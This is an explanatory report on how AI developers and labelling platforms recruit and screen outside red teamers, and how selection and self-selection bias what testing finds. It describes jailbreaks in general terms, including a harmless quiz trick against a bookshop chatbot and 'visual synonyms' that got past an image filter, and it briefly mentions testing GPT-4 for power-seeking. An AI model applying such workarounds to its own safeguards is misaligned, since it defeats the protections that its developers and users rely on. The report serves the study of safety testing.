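# Recruitment, Vetting and Selection Bias in AI Red-Teaming Expert Networks

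## What expert red teaming is and how outsiders come to do it

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix the fault. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own staff and other AI models for some of this work. They also pay outside testers, who range from virologists to hobbyists competing for prizes. Which testers are chosen, and which agree to take part, can affect what a developer learns about its model before releasing it to the public.

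The term "red teaming" comes from war-gaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, using red teams to simulate break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this adversarial history leads people to picture harm as the work of a hostile user and to overlook slower harms, such as a model that works badly for speakers of some dialects.

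As a harmless example of red teaming, suppose a bookshop instructs its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A tester asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The tester then asks for a ten-question quiz on the last chapter, with answers, and one of the answers includes the murderer's name. Practitioners call a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards a jailbreak. The tester records the prompt and the reply, the shop changes the chatbot, and the tester tries again.

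### Why a developer needs outsiders

Anyone can see that the bookshop's chatbot has failed, but some failures take expertise to recognise. Most readers cannot tell whether a model's laboratory protocol for growing a virus would work or leaves out a crucial step. A lawyer may spot at once that a confident legal answer rests on a case that does not exist, and a native speaker hears an insult that a translation loses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the need for such expertise as one of four reasons for going outside the company, and cites the scientists who helped assess how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues also expect that people will need to know more to judge the output of more capable models, which would leave fewer people able to do so with each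 generation.

Their other reasons are to find unforeseen risks, to find ways around existing safeguards, and to make testing more independent. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", prompts for things that look like the forbidden subject, got past the filter against sexual images. Ahmad and colleagues say that outsiders reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, meaning stakes that could sway what a tester looks for or reports. That independence is limited, because the developer still picks the outsiders and usually pays them.

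Getting past a model's safeguards and judging its output are different skills. A jailbreak specialist may extract a virus protocol without knowing whether it is dangerous, while a virologist who could judge the danger may never get past the model's refusal. In its review of human red-teaming studies, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists expert red-teamers, domain experts and crowdworkers separately.

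### Red teaming, expert probing and independent evaluation

One way around that difficulty is to test a model that doesn't refuse. For its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 releases, OpenAI gave a panel of invited specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, harmful or not. Each specialist devised an end-to-end biological scenario and worked through it with the model. They then scored the uplift, which is how much access to the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, both for an expert like themselves and for a novice.

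OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes subject-matter expert probing from red teaming. In expert probing, specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helps. Red teamers attack particular safeguards, and their attacks also supply material for later tests. In an independent evaluation, an outside organization applies its own methods and makes its own claim about what the model can do. For example, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures how long a task a model can complete. OpenAI also describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders check the developer's experiments without repeating them. It chose such a review for its open-weight gpt-oss models because few organizations outside the big laboratories could have run the experiments.

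The type of exercise affects who selects the participants and how each participant influences the results. In an independent evaluation, the developer chooses an organization, which chooses its own people. In red teaming and expert probing, the developer or a contractor chooses the individuals. One gifted attacker can find a vulnerability that everyone else missed, and it is real regardless of who else was on the team. When a panel's ratings are averaged, every member's rating affects the result, so a few unusually impressed or unimpressed virologists can shift the conclusion.

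Older documents distinguish less sharply between red teaming and expert probing. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defines red teaming as a structured process for probing systems for harmful capabilities, which would cover much of what the company now calls expert probing. Someone called a "red teamer" in a 2023 document may therefore never have attacked a safeguard.

### From 23 invited researchers to open arenas

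OpenAI dates its external red teaming to DALL-E 2, an early version of its image generator. In February 2022, before the release, the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to open the system only to trusted users at first. OpenAI took the advice and started with about 400 users, who were employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and creative people.

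In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team it, and more than 50 took part. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks. According to the card, OpenAI itself approached researchers and industry professionals in fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare.

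Until September 2023, red teamers had been selected separately for each major model. That month OpenAI announced an open call for a standing expert network, a list of approved specialists from which it would invite some to each project. Applications were due by December 1, 2023, and the page still showed them as closed in November 2026. Membership did not guarantee work, and a member might contribute as little as five hours in a year. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a list of that model's red teamers.

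Other exercises relied on crowds. Anthropic hired crowdworkers for an early one and released the resulting 38,961 attacks as a public dataset. At the hacker convention DEF CON, visitors attacked several companies' models at a live event. In late 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a virtual exercise with the US standards institute NIST. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as NIST's first AI red teaming event open to all US residents, but the organizers aimed their invitation mainly at professionals, including AI researchers, software engineers, lawyers and policymakers.

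Prize money attracted another group of outsiders. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models through a contest on Kaggle, a data-science site. Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* but asked who decides which risks deserve attention. OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for qualifying findings rather than hours worked. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models for most of the leading laboratories, has the largest crowd. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reported in May 2026 that about 15,000 people use Gray Swan's Arena, a platform for attacking models in competitions. One of them, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, had entered more than 1,000 challenges in under a year.

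In 2026, an outsider can red-team a model through a developer's network, through a bounty or contest, or on the staff of a partner organization. Outsiders can also work through labelling platforms, which are companies that supply AI developers with contract workers, from crowdworkers to people with doctorates, to write, test and grade model outputs.

Automated systems now also do a good deal of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests that used prompts from attacker models, such as OpenAI's own GPT-Red, alongside internal and external jailbreak testing. The choice of people still matters because much of the automation starts from what people found. Gray Swan trains its attacking agent, Shade, on data from the human competitors in the Arena. Ahmad and colleagues explain that for DALL-E 3, OpenAI used testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more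 like them. A subject that no tester thought to try would be missing from the seeds, and might well be missing from the prompts generated from them.

### The recruitment funnel

People who could usefully test a model have to pass through a series of stages before their findings reach the developer. Some drop out at each stage, and only a few remain at the end.

| Stage | Who decides | Who tends to drop out |
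|---|---|---|
| Reached | Developer or platform, by where it advertises and whom it asks | People outside its professional circles or working language |
| Applied | The candidate | People short of time, wary of secrecy or unwilling to help an AI company |
| Admitted | Developer or platform | People with no record to show, a conflict of interest or a failed trust check |
| Invited | Developer, project by project | Members whose field or language the project does not call for |
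| Active | The tester | People with demanding jobs, or whom the material distresses |
| Reporting | The tester, then the developer's rules on what counts | People whose findings fall outside the scope |

The last column is partly inference. OpenAI's 2023 call listed the criteria for its network but gave no count of applicants or members, so outsiders can't tell at which stage most people left the process. Ahmad and colleagues do document some of the pressures. They warn that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, a concern they consider greatest for members of marginalized groups. If these testers leave early, the project loses the people best placed to recognize certain harms.

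Expert networks do most of their selection when they admit and invite people, while public bounties do most of it when they judge submitted reports. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report that an attacker's text can hijack an AI agent only if the attack works at least half of the time, and it pays nothing for issues that are easy to find or already widely known. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI runs private campaigns from time to time for jailbreaks that touch on biological risk, but researchers have to apply to join, so these campaigns also select people at admission.

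### Selection bias and self-selection

Suppose a bus company wants to know whether its timetable suits the town, so it surveys passengers on the eight o'clock bus. Nearly all of them are content, but the people the timetable doesn't suit are driving instead. Surveying twice as many passengers would not help, because the survey would still miss the drivers. If the company instead posts a questionnaire to every household, everyone has a chance to answer, but most of the replies come from bus enthusiasts and people with a grievance.

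The bus passengers are an example of selection bias. In red teaming, selection bias is a systematic difference between what the chosen testers find or judge and what the intended population of testers would find or judge. The questionnaire is an example of self-selection, the part of that bias that comes from people's own choice to apply, accept or stay. A developer can reduce the rest of the bias by choosing testers differently, but self-selection is harder to reduce because people can decline an invitation.

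Whether a group of testers is biased depends on the intended population. Choosing virologists to judge virology is not bias, because they are the people the developer wants. Bias enters if the virologists who take part differ from other competent virologists in a way that affects their verdict, such as how alarmed they already were about AI. For other tests the right population is less obvious. To learn what a criminal could get out of a model, the developer would ideally watch criminals, but has to use stand-ins. To learn whether a reply demeans a group of people, it arguably needs members of that group. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people from the stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did.

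OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that its choice of testers favored people with higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding researchers had probably favored the risks that concerned academics and AI firms. These are OpenAI's own judgments about likely effects, and it did not estimate their size.

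Comparing different kinds of team also doesn't show how much recruitment affects what red teams find. Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdsourced teams kept to areas where attacks were easy, while specialists explored other risks in more depth. But the crowdsourced teams also had less time, and some of the specialists had access to models without safeguards. With more time and the same access, crowdworkers might have behaved much like specialists. Company staff had also often set the first testing priorities before any outsider arrived, and recruitment does not cause gaps that begin with those priorities.

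Isolating the effect of selection would require changing only the people, while keeping the model, hours, instructions and standard of competence the same. The question is then whether a different group of equally qualified people would have produced different findings, such as whether another 23 researchers would also have told OpenAI to hold back the release of DALL-E 2.

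## How AI developers recruit and screen individual experts

OpenAI and Anthropic have published partial accounts of three admissions procedures: the 2023 call for OpenAI's expert network, the 2024 call for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, and the biology bounties that OpenAI has run since July 2025. OpenAI sought expertise in a relevant field for its network, while Anthropic asked candidates for written answers to open questions. By 2026, applicants to OpenAI's biology programme had to give only their name, affiliation and experience.

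### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI's 2023 call listed 26 fields of interest. Some, such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, were obvious choices for testing dangerous capabilities. Others included anthropology, child safety, finance, linguistics and steganography (hiding one message inside another). Candidates did not need experience with AI. OpenAI told them it most valued their willingness to engage and bring their own perspective.

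OpenAI's selection criteria were demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, no conflicts of interest, a diverse or underrepresented background, diverse geographic representation, and fluency in more than one language. OpenAI also listed technical ability but marked it as not required.

A reviewer can check expertise against a CV, but some of the other criteria are hard to apply to one person. "Diverse geographic representation" describes a whole group, and OpenAI was admitting people on a rolling basis, so an applicant's chances would depend on whom it had already admitted. Selecting for passion could affect the network's conclusions. A chemist who thinks fears about AI and weapons are overblown has less reason to apply and may seem less passionate, yet a panel that rates those risks ought to include a few such chemists. OpenAI did not explain in the call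 how it would judge passion, how it would weigh the criteria, or who would read the applications.

OpenAI staff make a second selection for each project, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Staff first list their open questions about the model and the kinds of misuse that worry them, then use the list to decide which fields to cover and what mix of people to invite, considering profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. Then they choose which version of the model to give the testers and write the testers' instructions. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who knew about misleading images and bias in how pictures represent people.

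Ahmad and colleagues point out that outside experts help broaden the areas of testing. But experts can do this only if OpenAI invites them. If staff overlook a kind of risk when they set the priorities, they may also fail to invite the people who would have noticed it.

The small time commitment makes it easier for practising doctors and lawyers to join, but it also means that even a large network may do little testing. If 100 members gave five hours each, OpenAI would get 500 hours, about a quarter of a full-time employee's working year.

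OpenAI does not seem to have reopened the network. An earlier copy of its call for applicants, *Red Teaming Network*, includes a note added after the deadline that it "may re-open for future rounds in the near future". The current page gives the closing date without that sentence. The network was still in use a year later, when OpenAI named it as part of its existing testing in a December 2024 invitation for safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. That invitation, *Early access for safety testing*, was for people who wanted to build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities, and it closed on January 10, 2025.

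OpenAI's system cards have become less informative about where the company finds its testers, at least in the passages that introduce them. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. A footnote lists their self-reported fields, starting with cognitive science, chemistry, biology, physics, computer science and steganography. The 2023 call lists the same fields in the same order, which suggests that many of these testers came through the network, although OpenAI may have reused the list.

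OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) refers to "groups of external red teamers". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI credited "expert humans and external testers" with finding gaps in the safeguards. It did not describe the outside testers in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can't tell from these passages whether the testers came from OpenAI's red-teaming network, a bounty program or a contractor.

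### Anthropic's model-graded applications

In August 2024, Anthropic invited the public to apply for a bounty programme to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. It ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages such programmes for software developers. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* called for experienced AI security researchers and people who had already shown that they could find jailbreaks. The deadline was August 16, and Anthropic would contact successful applicants in the fall.

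*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic screened red-teaming applicants. Applicants chose a description of their jailbreaking experience, from "new and looking to get started" to part-time or hobbyist to full-time bounty hunter, and answered open-ended questions. Anthropic had its model Claude 3 Opus grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the highest scorers. It also considered how much time applicants could commit.

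| Stage | Number | How Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800 | Applications |
| Invited | 405 | Including six people recruited by other routes |
| Active | 183 (estimate) | People who made at least 15 queries and whom the safeguards blocked at least three times |
| Reports filed | 113 | Reports, not people |
| Reports analyzed | 85 | After removing 17 inapplicable reports, 9 on the wrong subject and 2 that resubmissions had replaced |

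Anthropic turned away about half of the applicants. Of the people it invited, 55% never became active, so the testers' own choices reduced the group about as much as Anthropic's screening did. This figure depends on the threshold for "active", which would exclude someone who gave up after ten queries or who ran many queries but rarely triggered the safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues don't say how many people filed reports. The 85 reports they analyzed came from at most 85 people, or about one in five of those invited, and from fewer if anyone filed more than one. The evidence about the safeguards therefore came from a much smaller group than the 405 people who passed the screen.

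Grading by a model is cheap and applies the same instructions to every applicant. It can also help people without credentials, because a hobbyist's thoughtful answer can outscore a professor's careless one. Most of the people Anthropic invited had jailbroken models before, but the group included newcomers as well as academics and experienced contractors.

It is less clear how well the three scores measure effort, skill and ethics. A careful answer is decent evidence of effort, at least on the application. For skill, the grader sees only how well someone can describe jailbreaking. Some very good attackers work by trial and error and may explain themselves badly, especially in a second language. Ethics is the hardest of the three to judge this way. An answer can expose someone who hasn't thought about the dangers or who admits to bad intentions, but a person who wants to misuse access has every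 reason to imitate a conscientious applicant and can ask a chatbot to help. A grader working from the answers alone also cannot confirm that the applicant's past work is real.

Anthropic could check whether the scores were useful by comparing them with what the testers later found. In their recruitment appendix, Sharma and colleagues plot the scores of the people they invited but do not relate them to results. Even that comparison would reveal little about rejected applicants, some of whom might have done well. To find out, Anthropic would have had to admit some low scorers at random and see how they performed. The appendix also omits the questions, the instructions to Claude, the passing score, and whether a person reviewed the grades.

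*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper from the same line of research, hints that admission to the bounty programme did not settle whether participants could be trusted. Its count of red-teaming queries excludes users for whom the safeguards refused 5% of queries or fewer, because they might have joined for something other than red teaming. Participants get free access to a model, so a few may have used it for ordinary work. The exclusion is a precaution and doesn't prove that anyone abused the access, but it relies on behaviour after admission, which an application form can't show.

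### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has recruited for its biology bounties through both invitations and applications. The first, in July 2025, offered prizes for a universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company would invite people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also review new applications. It wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Those OpenAI accepted had to sign an NDA.

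OpenAI opened applications on July 17 and closed them on July 29, the day testing began. It had less than two weeks to find and vet newcomers, but had already vetted the people on its list. The next round, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), had the same two routes and still required a plan. Applicants had three weeks, from August 25 to September 15, and testing began the next day.

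In April 2026, OpenAI began admitting testers in cohorts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept applications open for two months, and people who missed the first cohort stayed in consideration for later ones. The program also kept the trusted list. OpenAI seems to have stopped requiring a written plan by then, since VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) lists only name, affiliation and experience as requirements. OpenAI (2026) asked for the same three items in July, when it turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models. Applications are now rolling, and people who applied to the GPT-5.5 bounty do not need to reapply.

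OpenAI has not explained the change in these announcements. A self-taught jailbreaker with no university or company affiliation could have used the plan to make up for a thin record. Without it, reviewers have little to go on except applicants' affiliations and past work, which probably favors established researchers. But a 150-word plan is short, and by 2026 a chatbot could write a plausible one in seconds, so the plans may have stopped being useful to OpenAI.

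A shorter form might also attract more applicants. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models how the trouble of entering a bounty affects the number of experts who take part. Experts keep joining until the next one would gain nothing by it, which happens when

$$\pi_W(n^*; p_s) = c_f.$$

Here $n^*$ is the number of experts who join and $c_f$ is each expert's cost of getting past the entry hurdle. The left-hand side is what an expert can expect to earn at the posted bounty $p_s$, minus the effort of searching. This expected payoff falls as more experts compete for the same prize, so a higher hurdle makes joining worthwhile for fewer people. Suppose experts can expect to share $10,000 equally and searching takes no effort. Then 100 people will join if the application takes $100 worth of each person's time, but only 50 will if it takes $200 worth.

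The model assumes that everyone willing to make the effort to enter gets in, but OpenAI also rejects people. The equation is therefore a better guide to who applies than to who takes part. It also assumes that entry takes every expert the same effort. In OpenAI's programme, people on the trusted list receive an invitation and past applicants are already in the system, so only newcomers have to fill in the form. Even a short form therefore gives people OpenAI already knows a slight advantage.

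According to OpenAI's undated job advertisement, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, the person in this post reviews bounty applications and can "invite known experts when appropriate". Candidates need at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Someone with that background should be far better than a chatbot at judging whether an applicant is really a virologist. But the same employee also manages the challenge questions and leads the final biological review before OpenAI pays an award, so one specialist's view of the field could influence who gets in, what they attempt and which findings earn awards. OpenAI's announcements don't state the size of the trusted list, how people get on it, or how many places go to newcomers.

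### What other programmes disclose

Some developers accept findings from people they haven't selected beforehand. Google announced in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (2023) that it was extending its bug bounty to generative AI. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, compares Google's programme with those of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that Anthropic's model safety bounty remains invite-only. Google's programme covers security and privacy attacks, including attempts to extract a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Public bounties are separate from any private testing by invited specialists, so their rules don't show how a company such as Google DeepMind chooses a virologist.

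Bias bounties have also had light entry conditions. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reviews programmes that began between 2021 and 2024. Twitter required entrants to its 2021 contest to have a HackerOne account. Humane Intelligence required entrants to one of its challenges to be at least 18 and to sign a data-use waiver. The US Department of Defense accepted only contributors based in the United States and held a qualification stage.

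Developers vary in how much they disclose about the organizations that test for them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK AI safety institutes. One developer said it preferred not to identify its evaluators. Even when a company names an organization, outsiders may not learn which of the organization's staff did the testing or how it hired them.

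A developer could publish the numbers at each stage of admission without naming anyone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for a study of whether an unreleased model gave non-experts more help with weapons-related tasks than the internet did. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and answered questions about their citizenship, affiliations, degree, relevant courses and experience with language models. The researchers checked every registration by hand and ended up with 527 usable red teams.

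### The case for and against invitation lists

A list of known testers lets a developer start quickly. VPNCentral reported that testing in the April 2026 biology round would begin on April 28, five days after OpenAI announced the programme. In that time, a company can email people it has already vetted, but it would struggle to assess many strangers. Lists also limit the work of reviewing reports. Anthropic explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it made the programme invite-only so that it could give timely feedback.

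Developers also know more about returning testers. Anthropic's staff have read their earlier reports and can judge whether they were accurate and clear, which is much better evidence of skill than a score out of 5 for an essay. Someone who has kept sensitive information secret before is also a safer choice than a stranger, though a good record is no guarantee. Testers in the 2025 programme attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, and participants in its current programme receive a set of harmful biological questions. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak before it is widely known can help people who want to misuse a model, and they recommend strict control of access.

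The objection to lists is that they bring back the same people, and the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI make this likely. Anthropic began its 2025 round with researchers from the previous year's programme, though it also accepted new applications. When that round ended in May, the company moved the participants straight into another one for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI has used at least one tester repeatedly. Torin van den Bulk, from the security company ControlPlane, tested GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research, according to ControlPlane's *OpenAI Red Teaming*.

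Being chosen once can also make it easier to be chosen again. Ahmad and colleagues list "picking early winners" among the risks of red teaming, because testers see new models before their competitors and may gain an advantage in research or business. Testers also gain experience, which is one of the three things OpenAI now asks biology applicants about. A newcomer of equal ability has less experience to list, and the gap can widen with each round.

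How often the same people return is not public. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) allows participants to disclose their own membership but not anyone else's, so an outsider can't compile a list by asking one of them. At OpenAI, it would be easy to measure how often testers return if every system card named them, as the one for GPT-4o did.

Using the same experts repeatedly is more harmful for some tasks than for others. The person who last broke a safeguard is an excellent choice for testing whether its repair works. The same person may be a poor choice for finding problems that nobody has thought of, since people tend to go back to methods that have worked for them. In expert probing, using one panel for several models makes the ratings easier to compare, because differences between panels can't account for a change in the scores. But a panel that underestimates a danger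 will probably do so every time.

Anthropic has also tried open entry, letting the public attack a demonstration version of its safeguards from February 3 to 10, 2025. Carahsoft's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and four prize-winning teams. There were nearly twice as many participants as the estimated number of active testers in the invited programme, but Anthropic counted invited testers as active only after they had made 15 queries and been blocked three times. The invited testers also tested an earlier prototype, so comparing the two exercises can't show whether open entry finds more vulnerabilities. The challenge does suggest that a developer can manage open entry for a week when the public is testing a demonstration system.

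Developers have made few written commitments that would push them to look for testers beyond their lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, the task for which new testers are probably most valuable. The scores cover only written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

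A developer could keep its list of experts and still reserve some places in each round for people who have never tested for it. It could then publish the share of testers who were new and the share of valid findings that came from them. In 2023, OpenAI told applicants to its red-teaming network that it would emphasize new perspectives in later campaigns, and these two figures would show whether it has.

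## How labelling platforms recruit and screen specialists

A developer that wants testers from outside its own list can hire a labelling platform to find them. The developer describes the people it needs, and the platform finds, screens and pays the contractors. Mercor, a San Francisco startup whose procedures are unusually well documented, takes a margin on the client's pay rate once a contractor accepts a role.

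Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that companies are increasingly trying to shift red teaming from employees to outside data-work vendors, often overseas, but their essay doesn't measure how much of the work has moved. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did red teaming in China or worked close to it, including some outsourced workers. More than half of the 17 had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

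Mercor's clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor has advertised for red teamers, but that doesn't show that either company hired any through it. Most of its work is writing and grading material for training models, so evidence about its contractors in general may not apply to the few who attack safeguards.

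The platform has more information than anyone else in the chain, including each contractor's interview recording, background-check result and work history, and which client ordered each project. Clients can see a contractor's experience, skills, education and past employers. Mercor tells contractors the client's name when it invites them to a project, but forbids them to mention it publicly. HumanSignal, another supplier, has a similar rule in its *Conduct & confidentiality*, which still applies after the project ends.

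### Mercor's standing pools

Mercor no longer takes applications for two red-teaming jobs it advertised, "LLM Red Team Specialist" and "AI Red-Teamer". Visitors to the first listing now find one for *Machine Learning Expert*, and visitors to the second find one for *Data Analysis Expert*. Both replacements are standing pools, which stay open whether or not Mercor has work in the field.

To join Mercor's pool, an applicant uploads a résumé, confirms where they work from and talks to an AI interviewer, which takes about 20 minutes in total. Mercor then verifies the applicant's background and adds them to the pool. When a project needs a particular specialty, Mercor invites members who match to a separate listing that gives the pay, hours and client, and any hiring decision is made at that stage.

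Mercor tells applicants that it doesn't accept or reject them for the pool, and that an invitation may take a week or several months. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether they interviewed badly or no client needed their field. Outsiders also can't calculate an admission rate, although they can for Anthropic's 2024 bounty.

Mercor describes each pool as covering "the same expertise" as the closed job, but doesn't ask for experience of attacking models in either. The machine-learning pool is for people who have trained, evaluated or deployed machine-learning systems professionally, and its sample projects involve setting modelling problems and grading a model's code. A self-taught jailbreaker who has never had a machine-learning job would struggle to qualify. A closed listing for cybersecurity researchers leads to an even less suitable pool, *Life, Physical & Social Science Expert*,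 where Mercor asks for a graduate degree in one of those sciences and doesn't list cybersecurity among the fields. An automatic redirect may have chosen the wrong pool.

A candidate's early results carry over to later jobs. According to Mercor's *Assessments*, many jobs use the same skill tests, and passing a recommended one lets a person be considered for new roles without applying. Mercor also makes "instant offers", which hiring managers base on earlier interviews and tests. Reusing results saves good candidates from repeating the same interview, but one misjudged interview can keep a capable person out of several projects.

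### Referral payments

Mercor pays people to bring in others. A referrer receives 20% of what the new contractor earns, up to a cap of four times the hourly rate in the first offer that the contractor accepts, according to Mercor's referral rules. If that rate is $w$ and doesn't change, the referrer receives $0.2w$ for each hour the contractor works and reaches the cap after

$$\frac{4w}{0.2w} = 20 \text{ hours}.$$

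The referrer earns nothing more after the hire's first 20 hours of work, so the scheme rewards finding someone who can get hired and last that long, but pays nothing extra for finding someone outstanding.

Mercor also steers referrers towards people they already know, advising them that former colleagues are far more likely to succeed than strangers. A referrer can upload a file of LinkedIn contacts, see which of them match open jobs, and ask Mercor to write to them. Social scientists call this way of finding people snowball sampling, and Ren and colleagues used it to find some of their interviewees.

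If a virologist refers four well-qualified people from her old laboratory, all five may agree about which steps in growing a virus beginners fail at, because they learned their methods in the same place. A developer that asks the pool's virologists how much a model would help a novice could then receive five ratings that reflect one laboratory's opinion. Red teaming itself can have a similar problem, since people who learned to attack models together may try the same attacks.

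Mercor lets referrers advertise jobs publicly, and up to 100 people can sign up through one person's link in any 30 days, so a busy referrer may bring in many strangers. Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions* doesn't require the company to consider the people a referrer introduces, so the referral payments mainly affect who hears about the work. Mercor's *Know great people?* advertises more than 100,000 experts, but outsiders can't estimate how far acquaintance has shaped that pool without knowing what share came through referrals.

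### How well AI-run interviews work

Mercor's *AI Interview* calls the interview the "standard and only method for screening candidates", although the company also uses skill tests and, for some jobs, a paid six-hour trial. The AI interviewer asks questions about the role, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. Interviews are in English unless the job listing specifies otherwise. Candidates may retake an interview up to three times, and hiring managers can see how many times they did. Mercor doesn't give candidates the recording or transcript, so they can't check whether the system misheard them.

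*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that an AI interview can reward a communication style irrelevant to the job. Mercor advises candidates to be brief and avoid long pauses, because the interviewer may interrupt. A native Tagalog speaker who is excellent at recognising abuse in that language might sound hesitant in English and score badly.

The largest experiment on AI-run interviews, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), tested whether they help an employer gather information. The researchers worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications, all for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). They randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters evaluated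 every interview and made every hiring decision.

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days rose by 17%, according to the study's 2025 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces. Jabarian and Henkel found no fall in the productivity of those hired, and they link the gains to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review the notes.

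These results support using AI to ask interview questions, but give less support for letting it grade the answers, because people did all the grading. The interviews were also for customer service, where an interview is a fair sample of the job, whereas talking to an AI about jailbreaks for 20 minutes is a much poorer sample of the work of finding one.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what labelling platforms do, because the AI in its experiments also rated each candidate's skills. The candidates were applying for technical jobs through micro1, an online recruitment platform where two of the four authors work. In the first experiment, 1,108 people completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Some recruiters then saw only résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager interviewed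 the people both groups shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports.

With the reports, 46% of shortlisted candidates passed that final interview, compared with 29% without them. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. The second experiment made the AI interview part of a real application process for a junior job. The difference there was 20 points, but with only 70 finalists it could have arisen by chance. Neither experiment measured how well the people hired did the job.

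The interviews caught many people overstating their skills. In the second experiment, the AI rated about 21% of those who completed an interview as showing no ability in a required skill they had listed on their résumé. To check the ratings, an independent developer read 60 transcripts, judged three skills in each, and agreed with the AI in 96.1% of cases. This is good evidence that the AI grades a transcript much as an expert would, but it can't show whether a candidate had help with the answers or knew more than the questions tested.

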